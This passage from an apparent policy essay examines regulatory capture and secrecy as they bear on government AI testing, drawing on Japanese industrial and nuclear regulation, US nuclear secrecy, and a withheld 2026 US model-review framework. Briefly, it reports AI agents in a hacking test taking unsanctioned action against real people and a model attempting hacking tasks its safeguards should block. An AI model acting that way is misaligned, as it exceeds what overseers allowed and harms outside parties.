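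Industry money mostly influences agencies through elected politicians. Companies donate to legislators, who set the agency's budget and question its head. Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, points out that a diligent agency can be part of a captured system if the industry has persuaded legislators to cut the agency's funds.

The last route is a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Regulators come to believe that what is good for the industry is good for the public. Nobody strikes a bargain, so an investigator would find no evidence of one in bank records or diaries.

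Bagley uses the American pipeline safety agency to show how hard it can be to diagnose capture. Pipeline accidents had killed 60 people in five years, and auditors had repeatedly criticised the agency. It might have been captured, or it might have lacked legal powers, money or competent staff, or relied on state regulators who were themselves captured. Or the public may tolerate some explosions because preventing them all would cost too much. Bagley proposes a small body inside the executive branch to investigate agencies for capture, because inspectors general mostly look for fraud and waste, and Congress's auditors are reluctant to examine influence exerted through Congress.

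### From Bernstein to Stigler

In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. Olney expected it to become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it is only evidence of what one interested lawyer predicted.

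The political scientist Marver Bernstein turned this suspicion into a theory in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought regulatory commissions went through a life cycle:

1. Gestation: reformers campaign, often for decades, until a crisis forces a law through.
2. Youth: the new commission is keen but inexperienced, and faces an industry with better lawyers.
3. Maturity: the public loses interest, the commission's allies drift away, and its staff settle into managing the industry's routine problems.
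4. Old age: the commission mainly protects the existing companies, until a scandal starts the cycle again.

On this theory, capture requires no bribery or plotting at any stage, because the public stops paying attention while the industry doesn't. The AI testing bodies would still be at an early stage, so their good record so far is weak evidence of how they will behave in twenty years.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation and that officials design it mainly for the industry's benefit. His account did not rely on regulators declining over time. Governments can give out money and can forbid or compel actions, and an industry wants four favours from them: subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. Politicians want votes and campaign resources, which the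 industry can offer in return.

The public loses this trade because the loss is spread over many people while the gain goes to a few. Imagine a rule that takes one dollar from each of 100 million people and gives $20 million to each of five companies. Each company would hire lobbyists to keep its $20 million, but a citizen has little reason to fight over a dollar. Stigler tested the idea on occupational licensing and on state limits on truck weights, which he related to the strength of groups such as railways and farmers.

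Stigler thought researchers should work out a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. This method has a serious flaw because, as the economist Roger Noll objected, every regulation moves money from somebody to somebody else, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. David Moss and Jonathan Decker later re-examined a famous example, the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcasting band in 1927. Established stations gained from the refusal, but manufacturers and listeners had supported it too, and Moss and Decker found essentially no evidence of capture.

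Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares, comes closest to a fully proven case of capture. It admitted no new major airline for forty years. Yet in 1977 and 1978 its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, began dismantling its controls, which most of the big airlines wanted to keep. Neither Bernstein's cycle nor Stigler's market for favours predicts this.

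### One agency for one industry

An agency that oversees a single industry is likely to be more exposed to capture. Most of its visitors come from the same few companies, which are also the most likely next employers of its staff. If the industry shrinks, so does the agency. A body that deals with many industries can offend one without losing its purpose.

Splitting oversight among several regulators may also make collusion harder. The game theorists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed that when each regulator holds only part of the information about a company, each can do less for it, so the company has to strike more bargains. But McCarty's work on complexity suggests that dividing scarce experts among regulators can leave each regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. AI resembles McCarty's case more closely because few people can test frontier models.

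A single agency is also easier to watch. If a dozen departments share responsibility for AI, a reporter or a congressional committee has to follow a dozen sets of meetings, and each department can blame another. Moss and Carpenter cite several studies in which publicity weakened industry influence. In one of them, the political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that the American mine safety agency, which regulates a single industry, enforced the rules more aggressively after well-publicised disasters. Frontier AI gets a great deal of press attention at present, which favours the single agency, but Bernstein's warning was about the years after the attention fades.

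*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central regulator on the grounds that AI threatens the business of schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, all of which would lobby it. But if these groups push in different directions, it becomes harder for AI developers to capture the agency, though also harder for the agency to decide anything. The objection is much stronger against an agency that regulates every use of AI than against one that only tests models, because lawyers and teachers have little reason to lobby a testing agency.

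### Features that resist capture

American lawyers have usually tried to protect regulators by limiting the president's power to dismiss them. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argued that this guards against at best one danger, since an industry can also put pressure on an agency through Congress. She identified five other features that help an agency withstand one-sided pressure. Gillian Metzger's review for Jotwell lists guaranteed funding; expertise requirements and limits on officials moving to industry; ties with other agencies and the states; and the ability to gather and publish information, testify to Congress and go to court independently.

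Barkow tested these ideas on two consumer regulators. The Consumer Product Safety Commission was weak even though it had several members, whom the law protected from dismissal at will. Congress controlled its budget and in 1981 told it to rely on voluntary industry standards where they worked. By law, the commission must also give a manufacturer notice and a chance to comment before it publishes information naming the manufacturer's product. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, gets its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress.

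That funding protected the bureau from Congress for some years, but not from the president. The bureau's director decides whether to draw the money, and in February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more for the next quarter and ordered staff to stop most of their work.

Barkow's list has become more useful since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because most of it doesn't depend on removal protection. The right to publish is probably the most valuable item for an AI tester. Limits on moving to industry make recruiting harder than one might expect, since many of the engineers who accept two-year government posts expect to go back to a company. A short ban on dealing with their former agency would deter fewer of them than a ban on joining a developer at all.

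### Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry

Japan's government created the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) in 1949 and renamed it the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in 2001. MITI is a case for studying what happens when officials work very closely with the companies they oversee. It was a broad industrial ministry, responsible for trade, energy, steel, cars, electronics and much else, so it can't show how a single-technology agency would perform.

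MITI's main tool was administrative guidance, meaning advice with no legal force. Officials would suggest that a company cut its output, postpone a new plant or merge with a rival. Companies mostly agreed because the ministry controlled other things they needed. Until 1964 it decided who got foreign currency to import materials and technology. In 1965 Sumitomo Metal Industries refused to follow the ministry's production limits for steel, but gave in after MITI threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal.

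The American government's requests that OpenAI and Anthropic limit the release of new models closely resemble administrative guidance. No law obliged the companies to agree, but the government was also a customer and could impose export controls.

Retired officials strengthened the ministry's ties to industry. Career officials joined the ministry in yearly classes, and when one member of a class reached the top post, his classmates resigned, often in their early fifties. The ministry then helped them find positions in companies and trade associations. The Japanese call this practice *amakudari*, "descent from heaven". A law restricted moves to closely related companies for two years, but officials could get exemptions. Former officials could convey the ministry's wishes to the companies, and serving officials had good reason to stay on friendly terms with firms that might employ them.

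In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), the political scientist Chalmers Johnson gave the ministry much of the credit for Japan's economic growth, which was close to 10% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. In his view, a small elite of officials, recruited by a hard examination, set long-term goals and used the market to reach them. Politicians shielded these officials from interest groups that wanted short-term favours. On this account, MITI could be close to industry without being captured because it controlled resources that companies could not get elsewhere.

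Beason and Weinstein (1993), in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)*, measured how much cheap credit, subsidy, tax relief and trade protection each sector received compared with the average. If MITI had picked winners, support should have gone mainly to growing sectors. But a disproportionate amount went to slow-growing ones, and Beason and Weinstein found no evidence that support raised productivity.

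Pinkovskiy repeated the test for the 1990s in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade* (2008), which he wrote as an undergraduate at Columbia University with advice from Weinstein. He left out trade protection and added sectors outside manufacturing. In some of his figures below, the loan column gives the state-owned Japan Development Bank's share of a sector's borrowing, in percentage points above or below the average.

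| Sector | Output growth, % a year | Productivity growth, % a year | Development bank loans | Tax relief, points above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical machinery | 6.4 | 8.0 | −0.9 | 2.6 |
| Transport equipment | 2.3 | 2.3 | −0.2 | 2.6 |
| Electricity, gas and water | 2.1 | −2.1 | 81.1 | −1.4 |
| Petroleum refining | 1.6 | −3.3 | 16.2 | −0.1 |
| Mining | −3.1 | −1.6 | 0.3 | 14.1 |

The fastest-growing sector got less than its share of cheap loans, and the largest tax relief went to an industry in decline. Across all sectors, Pinkovskiy found no reliable link between support and productivity growth. Tax relief appeared to help when he excluded mining, but he thought this result came from tax records that combined several kinds of machinery.

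These results are strong evidence against the claim that subsidies and loans drove Japan's growth. The economist Douglas Irwin, quoted in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017), adds that cars and consumer electronics, Japan's greatest successes, had little government support, while MITI failed in biotechnology and computers. One of its computer projects, the "Fifth Generation" programme, was an early attempt at AI. MITI spent about $400 million on it between 1982 and 1992, aiming to build computers that could reason, but it produced no commercial success.

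Economists can count loans and subsidies, but neither study measures administrative guidance or the licensing of foreign technology, which were central to Johnson's account. MITI had also lost many of its powers by the 1990s. Governments tend to help struggling industries, so slow growth may have caused the support. The figures don't prove capture either. Pinkovskiy concludes that politics explains the pattern better than economic strategy does, but elected politicians may have protected miners' jobs because voters wanted them to.

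### Nuclear safety inside the promoting ministry

The evidence of capture is much stronger for MITI's nuclear work. The ministry promoted nuclear power, and from the late 1970s it also licensed commercial reactors. In 2001 the government gave responsibility for nuclear safety to a new body, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), but placed it inside METI, alongside the agency that promoted nuclear energy. Staff rotated between NISA and the rest of the ministry. In 2007 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged NISA effectively independent of the promoting agency and suggested that the law make this clearer.

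On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed 1,167 people. In its July 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made, blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and described their relationship as regulatory capture. It also criticised how the prime minister's office had intervened in the emergency.

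The commission's evidence included a 1993 case in which Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power and asked the power companies to help write the reasons for not doing so. By 2006 both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power, but NISA did not order TEPCO to prepare for one. The companies' trade association had lobbied against tighter rules because they might lead to reactor shutdowns and lost lawsuits.

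This case comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than most accusations of capture do. The public interest was clear, since a nuclear plant should survive losing its power supply. The rules fell short of it, and the commission had documents showing what the industry had done. The cause is less certain. In 2010 the government planned for nuclear power to supply about half of Japan's electricity by 2030, so METI had its own reasons to avoid expensive new rules. A separate government inquiry put more weight on a shared belief that a severe accident could not happen. Industry pressure, METI's own goals and this belief probably all played a part, and METI was unlikely to resist the industry when both wanted reactors.

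METI officials also moved into jobs in the industry. In May 2011 the ministry disclosed that 68 former officials had taken jobs at power companies over the previous fifty years. One of them, Toru Ishida, had headed the agency that promoted nuclear energy and became an adviser to TEPCO about four months after he retired. He resigned from the TEPCO post after the Fukushima accident.

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms with the Diet's consent. The authority sits under the environment ministry, and the law limits its staff's return to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The commissioners hold most of their meetings in public. Most of the first staff came from the bodies the authority replaced, so the new design had to change how largely the same people behaved.

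The authority seems to have done so, though imperfectly. Its new safety rules kept most of Japan's reactors shut for years, and in November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because of a possible active fault underneath. In December 2022, however, campaigners revealed that its staff had met METI officials privately about letting reactors run for more than 60 years. The commissioners accepted the change two months later in an unusual split vote of four to one.

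Two lessons from Japan apply to AI. MITI's broad remit did not protect its nuclear officials from capture, because they still dealt with the same few companies. NISA's separate name and safety-only mandate did not make it independent while it shared a minister and a career ladder with the officials promoting nuclear power. The American AI testing centre is in a similar position inside the Commerce Department.

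### Has industry captured AI policy?

Several features of AI should make capture easy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names rapid change, concentrated resources and companies that know far more than officials. Five or six American developers build most of the models that the testing bodies examine. Developers give access voluntarily, so an evaluator who embarrasses one may wait longer for its next model.

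People also move between government and AI companies. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before she joined the British institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its American counterpart, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the British taskforce, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025 and said he would give the fees to charity. None of these moves proves that anybody changed a decision.

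*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with mostly American experts from government, universities and advocacy groups. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. One interviewee compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because so few credible experts were independent of the industry.

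Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three talked about companies using rules to shut out competitors, and one of those said entry barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. These are informed opinions from a small group that included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues also warn against declaring policy captured while the debate is still going on.

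Industry lobbying on AI is easy to document. Industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral, and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act. The final Act still put duties on general-purpose models, with lighter ones for open-source developers, so the lobbying succeeded only in part.

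Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common mechanisms included disregarding existing laws and interpreting them in contentious ways. Ten instances, six of them in the United States, involved people moving between government and industry.

The total is less informative than it looks. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure how much capture occurs, and their list of mechanisms includes hyping a technology and complaining about unfair rules, which companies can do without changing any policy. The results also depended heavily on the source of the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that the researchers' circle collected, but in 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Before discussion, the two people reading each article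 chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of capture in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American government proposals and requests for information about AI. They extracted the evidence that each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow capture. This fits the 2024 interviews, in which only one expert mentioned flooding officials with information. The study provides little evidence about private meetings, which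 leave no comparable record.

There is not yet enough evidence to call the American testing centre's halt in publishing a case of capture. Publishing test results plausibly serves the public, and the government moved away from it, so the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test could be met. The third requires evidence that developers sought the halt. The halt could be explained equally well by a White House that wanted to control the findings for its own reasons.

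### Favours and punishments

In capture theory, industry pushes government, but a government can also push companies or choose among them. The legal scholar Fred McChesney argued in 1987 that politicians can profit by threatening an industry with harmful rules and then accepting its support in return for not imposing them. A company that donates under such a threat is closer to a victim of government than a captor of it.

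Everson and Pasternak, in *How Industry Insiders Are Running the Department of Commerce*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reviewed financial disclosures from about 110 Trump appointees at the department that houses the testing centre and judged that 30 had significant conflicts of interest. Their most serious charge is that the department now intervenes in the economy to benefit particular companies. In January 2026, for example, it agreed to invest $1.6 billion in USA Rare Earth while Cantor Fitzgerald was the lead firm arranging a separate $1.5 billion private fundraising for the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to run Cantor Fitzgerald, and his sons now chair it. In March 2026 the firm also held $310 million of shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. An AI tester under such a secretary will have trouble convincing a rival company that its results are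 neutral, even though a conflict of interest does not prove that a decision was corrupt.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a government can punish an AI company. Mitchell relays an Axios report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model while the Pentagon was calling the company a supply chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its products endangered national security. Elon Musk, by contrast, put about $250 million into groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues, and the same government tests models built by his company xAI. There is no public evidence that test results have been skewed for or against either company.

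Japan eventually limited informal pressure on companies through its Administrative Procedure Act of 1993. Under the Act, officials may not penalise a company for declining administrative guidance, and they must generally put the guidance in writing if the company asks. If a similar rule covered requests to AI developers, a company that refused a request would have a document to take to court, and outsiders could check whether its competitors had received the same request.

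## What secrecy protects and what it hides

A written request helps outsiders only if they can read it. An AI overseer has good reason to keep some files secret, because they would help an attacker. It may also keep files secret to hide its mistakes, as any office might, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

### Five kinds of information

| Information | Who could be harmed by release | Who can't check the agency without it |
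|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in detail, such as a working hacking tool | The public | Outside scientists who might spot an exaggerated or missed danger |
| Model weights and trade secrets | The developer, and the public if the model is dangerous | Almost nobody |
| Test methods | Anyone relying on the tests, if developers train models on the questions | Other testers, and developers who think a test was unfair |
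| Test results | The developer, and anyone exposed to a weakness that nobody has fixed | Customers, sectoral regulators, legislators and voters |
| Reasons for decisions | Rarely anyone, unless the reasons repeat details from the other rows | Everyone, including the courts |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for model weights, because a voter or a judge can assess an agency's work without them. The main worry is theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could create a target for attackers, which is a reason for the overseer to hold as little of this material as it can.

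An agency can keep its test questions secret and still publish how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how the testers score it. If a developer has seen the exact questions, it can train a model to answer them, and the score then means very little. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a new American programme that, for this reason, tests models on data their developers haven't seen.

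Deciding whether to publish test results is harder, because a bad result loses the developer money whether or not it is accurate. Still, most of the danger in publishing a result passes once somebody has fixed the weakness it reveals. The case for secrecy is weakest for the reasons behind decisions, but the history of nuclear energy shows that officials keep those secret anyway.

### Secret from the moment of creation

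In the United States, government information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made an exception for nuclear energy by creating a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of their fissionable material and the use of that material to produce power. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because anything that fits the definition is secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government, and it stays secret until officials remove it from the category.

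The government tested the idea in court in 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. No higher court ruled on whether the government can own a private person's idea in this way.

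India's Atomic Energy Act of 1962 let the government declare unpublished information restricted if it concerned nuclear materials, reactors or the plants that processed fuel. Such information was not restricted automatically. The Act also barred officials from disclosing, without permission, anything they learned while carrying out their duties under it. The government used the Act well beyond weapons. In the 1990s civil liberties groups went to court for the list of safety problems that Gopalakrishnan's staff at the safety board had compiled. The government invoked the Act, and in January 2004 the Supreme Court agreed that it could withhold the list. The 2025 law that replaced the Act kept a power to restrict nuclear information.

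The United States has no AI equivalent of Restricted Data, the secrecy category for nuclear information. Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model can generally still tell the public. If Congress extended the nuclear category to AI, it would silence outside researchers, who find many of the flaws in AI models, as well as officials.

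### What nuclear secrecy hid

Between 1951 and 1962 the AEC and the military exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada, usually when the wind would carry fallout away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles. The fallout often went to Utah. In a 1957 booklet, the AEC told people living nearby, "Your best action is not to be worried about fallout."

In the spring of 1953, after several tests with heavy fallout, ranchers around Cedar City, Utah, lost about 4,400 of some 11,700 sheep. Some veterinarians who examined the animals thought radiation had contributed. In its public report in January 1954, the AEC blamed poor feed and harsh range conditions. The ranchers sued, but Judge Sherman Christensen believed the government's experts and ruled against the ranchers in 1956.

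Congressional hearings in 1979 brought out documents that the ranchers had never seen. In 1982 Christensen set aside his own judgment, finding that government officials had deceived his court by withholding evidence and pressuring witnesses. An appeals court ruled that this was not fraud and reinstated the original judgment. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1986, so the ranchers never won. Harold Knapp, a former AEC scientist, had meanwhile calculated that radioactive particles in the sheep's digestive tracts were enough to explain the deaths.

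People who had lived downwind fared little better in court. In 1984 Judge Bruce Jenkins found the government negligent, mainly because it had failed to warn and monitor them, and awarded damages in ten of 24 test cases. An appeals court overturned the awards in 1987 because the law protects the government from lawsuits over policy choices. Congress apologised in 1990 and offered $50,000 to people with certain cancers who had lived in the affected counties. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute published a study that Congress had ordered 14 years earlier on radioactive iodine from the tests. Estimates based on it range from about 11,000 to 212,000 additional thyroid cancers, most of them treatable.

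After fallout fogged photographic film in 1951, the AEC agreed to give Kodak and other manufacturers advance notice of tests and maps of where the fallout might land. Dairy farmers, whose cows ate the contaminated grass, got no such warning. The manufacturers could threaten an expensive lawsuit, while the farmers didn't know they had grounds for complaint.

Secrecy also covered experiments on people. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic bomb project and its successors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, in most cases without telling them what it was. In April 1947 an AEC memo ordered officials to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", a reason that doesn't mention national security.

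The patients' names became public only in 1993, when Eileen Welsome of the *Albuquerque Tribune* tracked several of them down. President Clinton then appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, whose members could see classified files. The committee reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used tiny tracer doses that probably did no physical harm. But the committee found that officials had sometimes kept information from patients and the public to avoid embarrassment or liability, and it recommended an apology and compensation in those cases.

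The committee also examined deliberate releases of radiation into the air. In the largest, in December 1949, the Hanford plutonium works released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plants. Secrecy protected a valuable detection method at the time, but it had much less purpose by 1986, when the neighbours learned of the release.

The AEC's duty to promote nuclear energy gave it a motive to hide all this, as it did with the unpublished reactor accident study. Secrecy law let it do so and made it hard for anyone to discover that it was acting on that motive.

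### What classification achieved

The case for nuclear secrecy is strongest for the first few years. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured impure graphite and got a discouraging result, and the German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. If Fermi had published, the Germans might have chosen graphite. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because another German physicist had identified the impurity, and the army may have chosen heavy water because of cost.

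Historians commonly estimate that Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building its first bomb, which it tested in 1949. If so, secrecy presumably delayed countries without spies by a similar amount. But secrecy can also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging a bomb programme.

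The secret of bomb design was losing its value by the 1960s. In the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information, and they produced a credible design. The hard part of making a bomb is getting the uranium or plutonium, and officials were slower to protect the knowledge needed for that. The United States did not ask its allies to classify work on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, until 1960, after an unclassified American project had reported how to build a simple one.

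Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people expected in the 1960s, but export controls, inspections, alliances and the 1968 non-proliferation treaty came in the same decades, so nobody can say how much classification contributed. It probably delayed proliferation by years, mostly early on, and mostly by protecting technical details that an enemy could use directly.

Some of this argument applies even more strongly to AI. A bomb design is useless without fissile material, whereas a copied file of weights is the complete product, so secrecy about weights is more valuable than secrecy about bomb designs. A software vulnerability, by contrast, becomes less useful to attackers once the software's owner has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Neither argument supports hiding why an official allowed a release.

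### The American testing framework

Testing was not very open before this year. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about tests, so the public saw results because the testing centre, then called CAISI, chose to publish them.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, changed who decided what to disclose. The agencies responsible for its classified hacking test share the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The same agencies were also to design the voluntary framework for early government access to models, but the order's text in the Federal Register includes no instruction to classify that framework.

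A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the account, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, was one of the officials behind the instruction. Some of his colleagues thought the order was giving a new group the work CAISI already did. The newspaper linked the instruction to fears that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those fears are a serious reason to withhold details, but they don't explain pausing all reports about models.

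The halt was only partial. On 17 July CAISI (2026) reported, among other findings, that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The following week CAISI (2026) and Britain's AISI released joint results on another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. It also tried to carry out hacking tasks that its safeguards should have blocked.

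These reports show that a government can publish useful hacking results, including scores, error ranges and a description of the test, without publishing the attacks themselves. They used American models as the standard of comparison, so the officials evidently did not consider every American score dangerous to publish. But the public no longer gets a full report on an American model.

Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models may have narrowed in scope. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to the commerce secretary on 13 August about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. In the letter, he points out that the administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study these topics and publish its evaluations as appropriate (House Select Committee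 on the CCP Democrats, 2026). A finding that a chatbot avoids a political subject would not help a hacker, so the security argument hardly applies. However, Khanna was relying on press reports and did not claim to know who had made the decision.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but described none of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the White House invited industry partners to a meeting about it the next day. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the public still hadn't seen it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the document published, and that the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. This resembles the case of Kodak's fallout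 maps, because the companies with the most bargaining power knew the arrangements while smaller competitors and the public had to guess.

Members of Congress from both parties objected to some part of the secrecy. The Republican objection came in a June letter from Senator Budd's office. In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking what influence the industry had on the framework.

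The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, presents the group's argument that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products, without any law authorizing it to do so. This is a plaintiff's claim, and the government calls the scheme voluntary. Only the framework's text could settle how voluntary it is.

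The first batch of records ran to 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. The AI critic Gary Marcus showed this when he posted some of them in mid-September. He could learn little beyond the names of two White House science officials who had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

On 30 October the government refused the rest. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site, goes through the government's list. It has 30 records totalling 60 pages:

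- the framework, seven pages long and dated 31 July, which the government withheld on grounds that include national security
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority for the scheme
- 28 messages, 46 pages in all, most of them emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

The government argued that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. That is a reasonable ground for hiding a hospital's or bank's name from hackers, but it does little to justify hiding how officials chose it. The government also said it could not separate out any part of any record for release. That is hard to believe of a document inviting companies to volunteer, which presumably tells them whom to contact and how long a review takes. A judge can read the records in private and decide whether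 the government may withhold them, but no judge had ruled when the list appeared.

No public version of the framework has appeared since, though the testing centre has continued to publish on methods. In late November it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", roughly how much a model adds to what people can do without it (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). NIST also lists guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. So by December, Americans could read how the government thinks others should test models, but not the terms of its own reviews.

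### What a security agency and a White House office each keep secret

Putting oversight in a security agency makes secrecy about methods and results more likely. Its staff work with classified material all day, and they can go to prison for leaking but are seldom punished for classifying too much. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. But security agencies also have more secure storage and know more about real attackers, which matters for the top two rows of the table.

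Closeness to the president also hides the reasons for decisions. The government withheld the draft order partly on the grounds that it was presidential communications and legal advice. American courts have held that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover White House units whose only job is to advise the president. The public usually cannot request these units' records until five years after the president leaves office. If an AI overseer became such a unit, outsiders could not even get a list of the records it was withholding.

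In theory, an ordinary department avoids both problems, but CAISI was in one when the White House told it to stop publishing, well before its staff began reporting informally to the White House. A security focus does not always lead to secrecy either. The AI Security Institute (AISI) works closely with British intelligence, yet it disclosed an embarrassing failure in which AI agents in one of its hacking tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The AEC usually classified events like that. But no law required AISI to disclose the incident, and a later government could tell it to keep similar ones secret.

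### Which safeguards fit

Secret programmes are traditionally checked by legislators with access to the files. This arrangement suits the details of dangerous capabilities, which almost nobody else should see, but legislators lack technical expertise. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, after a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate it because the rules stopped him from consulting staff or outside experts. He put a copy of the letter in a safe, and the public learned of the programme two years later. Legislators who oversee AI tests would need cleared engineers on their staff and a procedure for releasing a finding over the agency's objection.

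Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American departments, can read classified files and interview staff, so they are well placed to answer a narrow question, such as whether somebody changed a test result after a call from the White House. But they depend on the president's restraint. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

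Delayed publication suits test results best. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it in public. An AI tester could likewise publish its results when the developer has fixed the problem, or on a fixed date after release if the developer hasn't. The law has to set that date, or the secrecy could continue indefinitely. The reported instruction to CAISI was a pause with no end date, and Restricted Data is never declassified automatically. The government automatically opens most other classified records after 25 years, but that would be too late to be useful for AI.

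Requests under the Freedom of Information Act are too slow to replace a publication date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record backlog in the 2025 fiscal year and an average wait of 171 days for a simple request to the Education Department. The government has 30 days to examine a new model.

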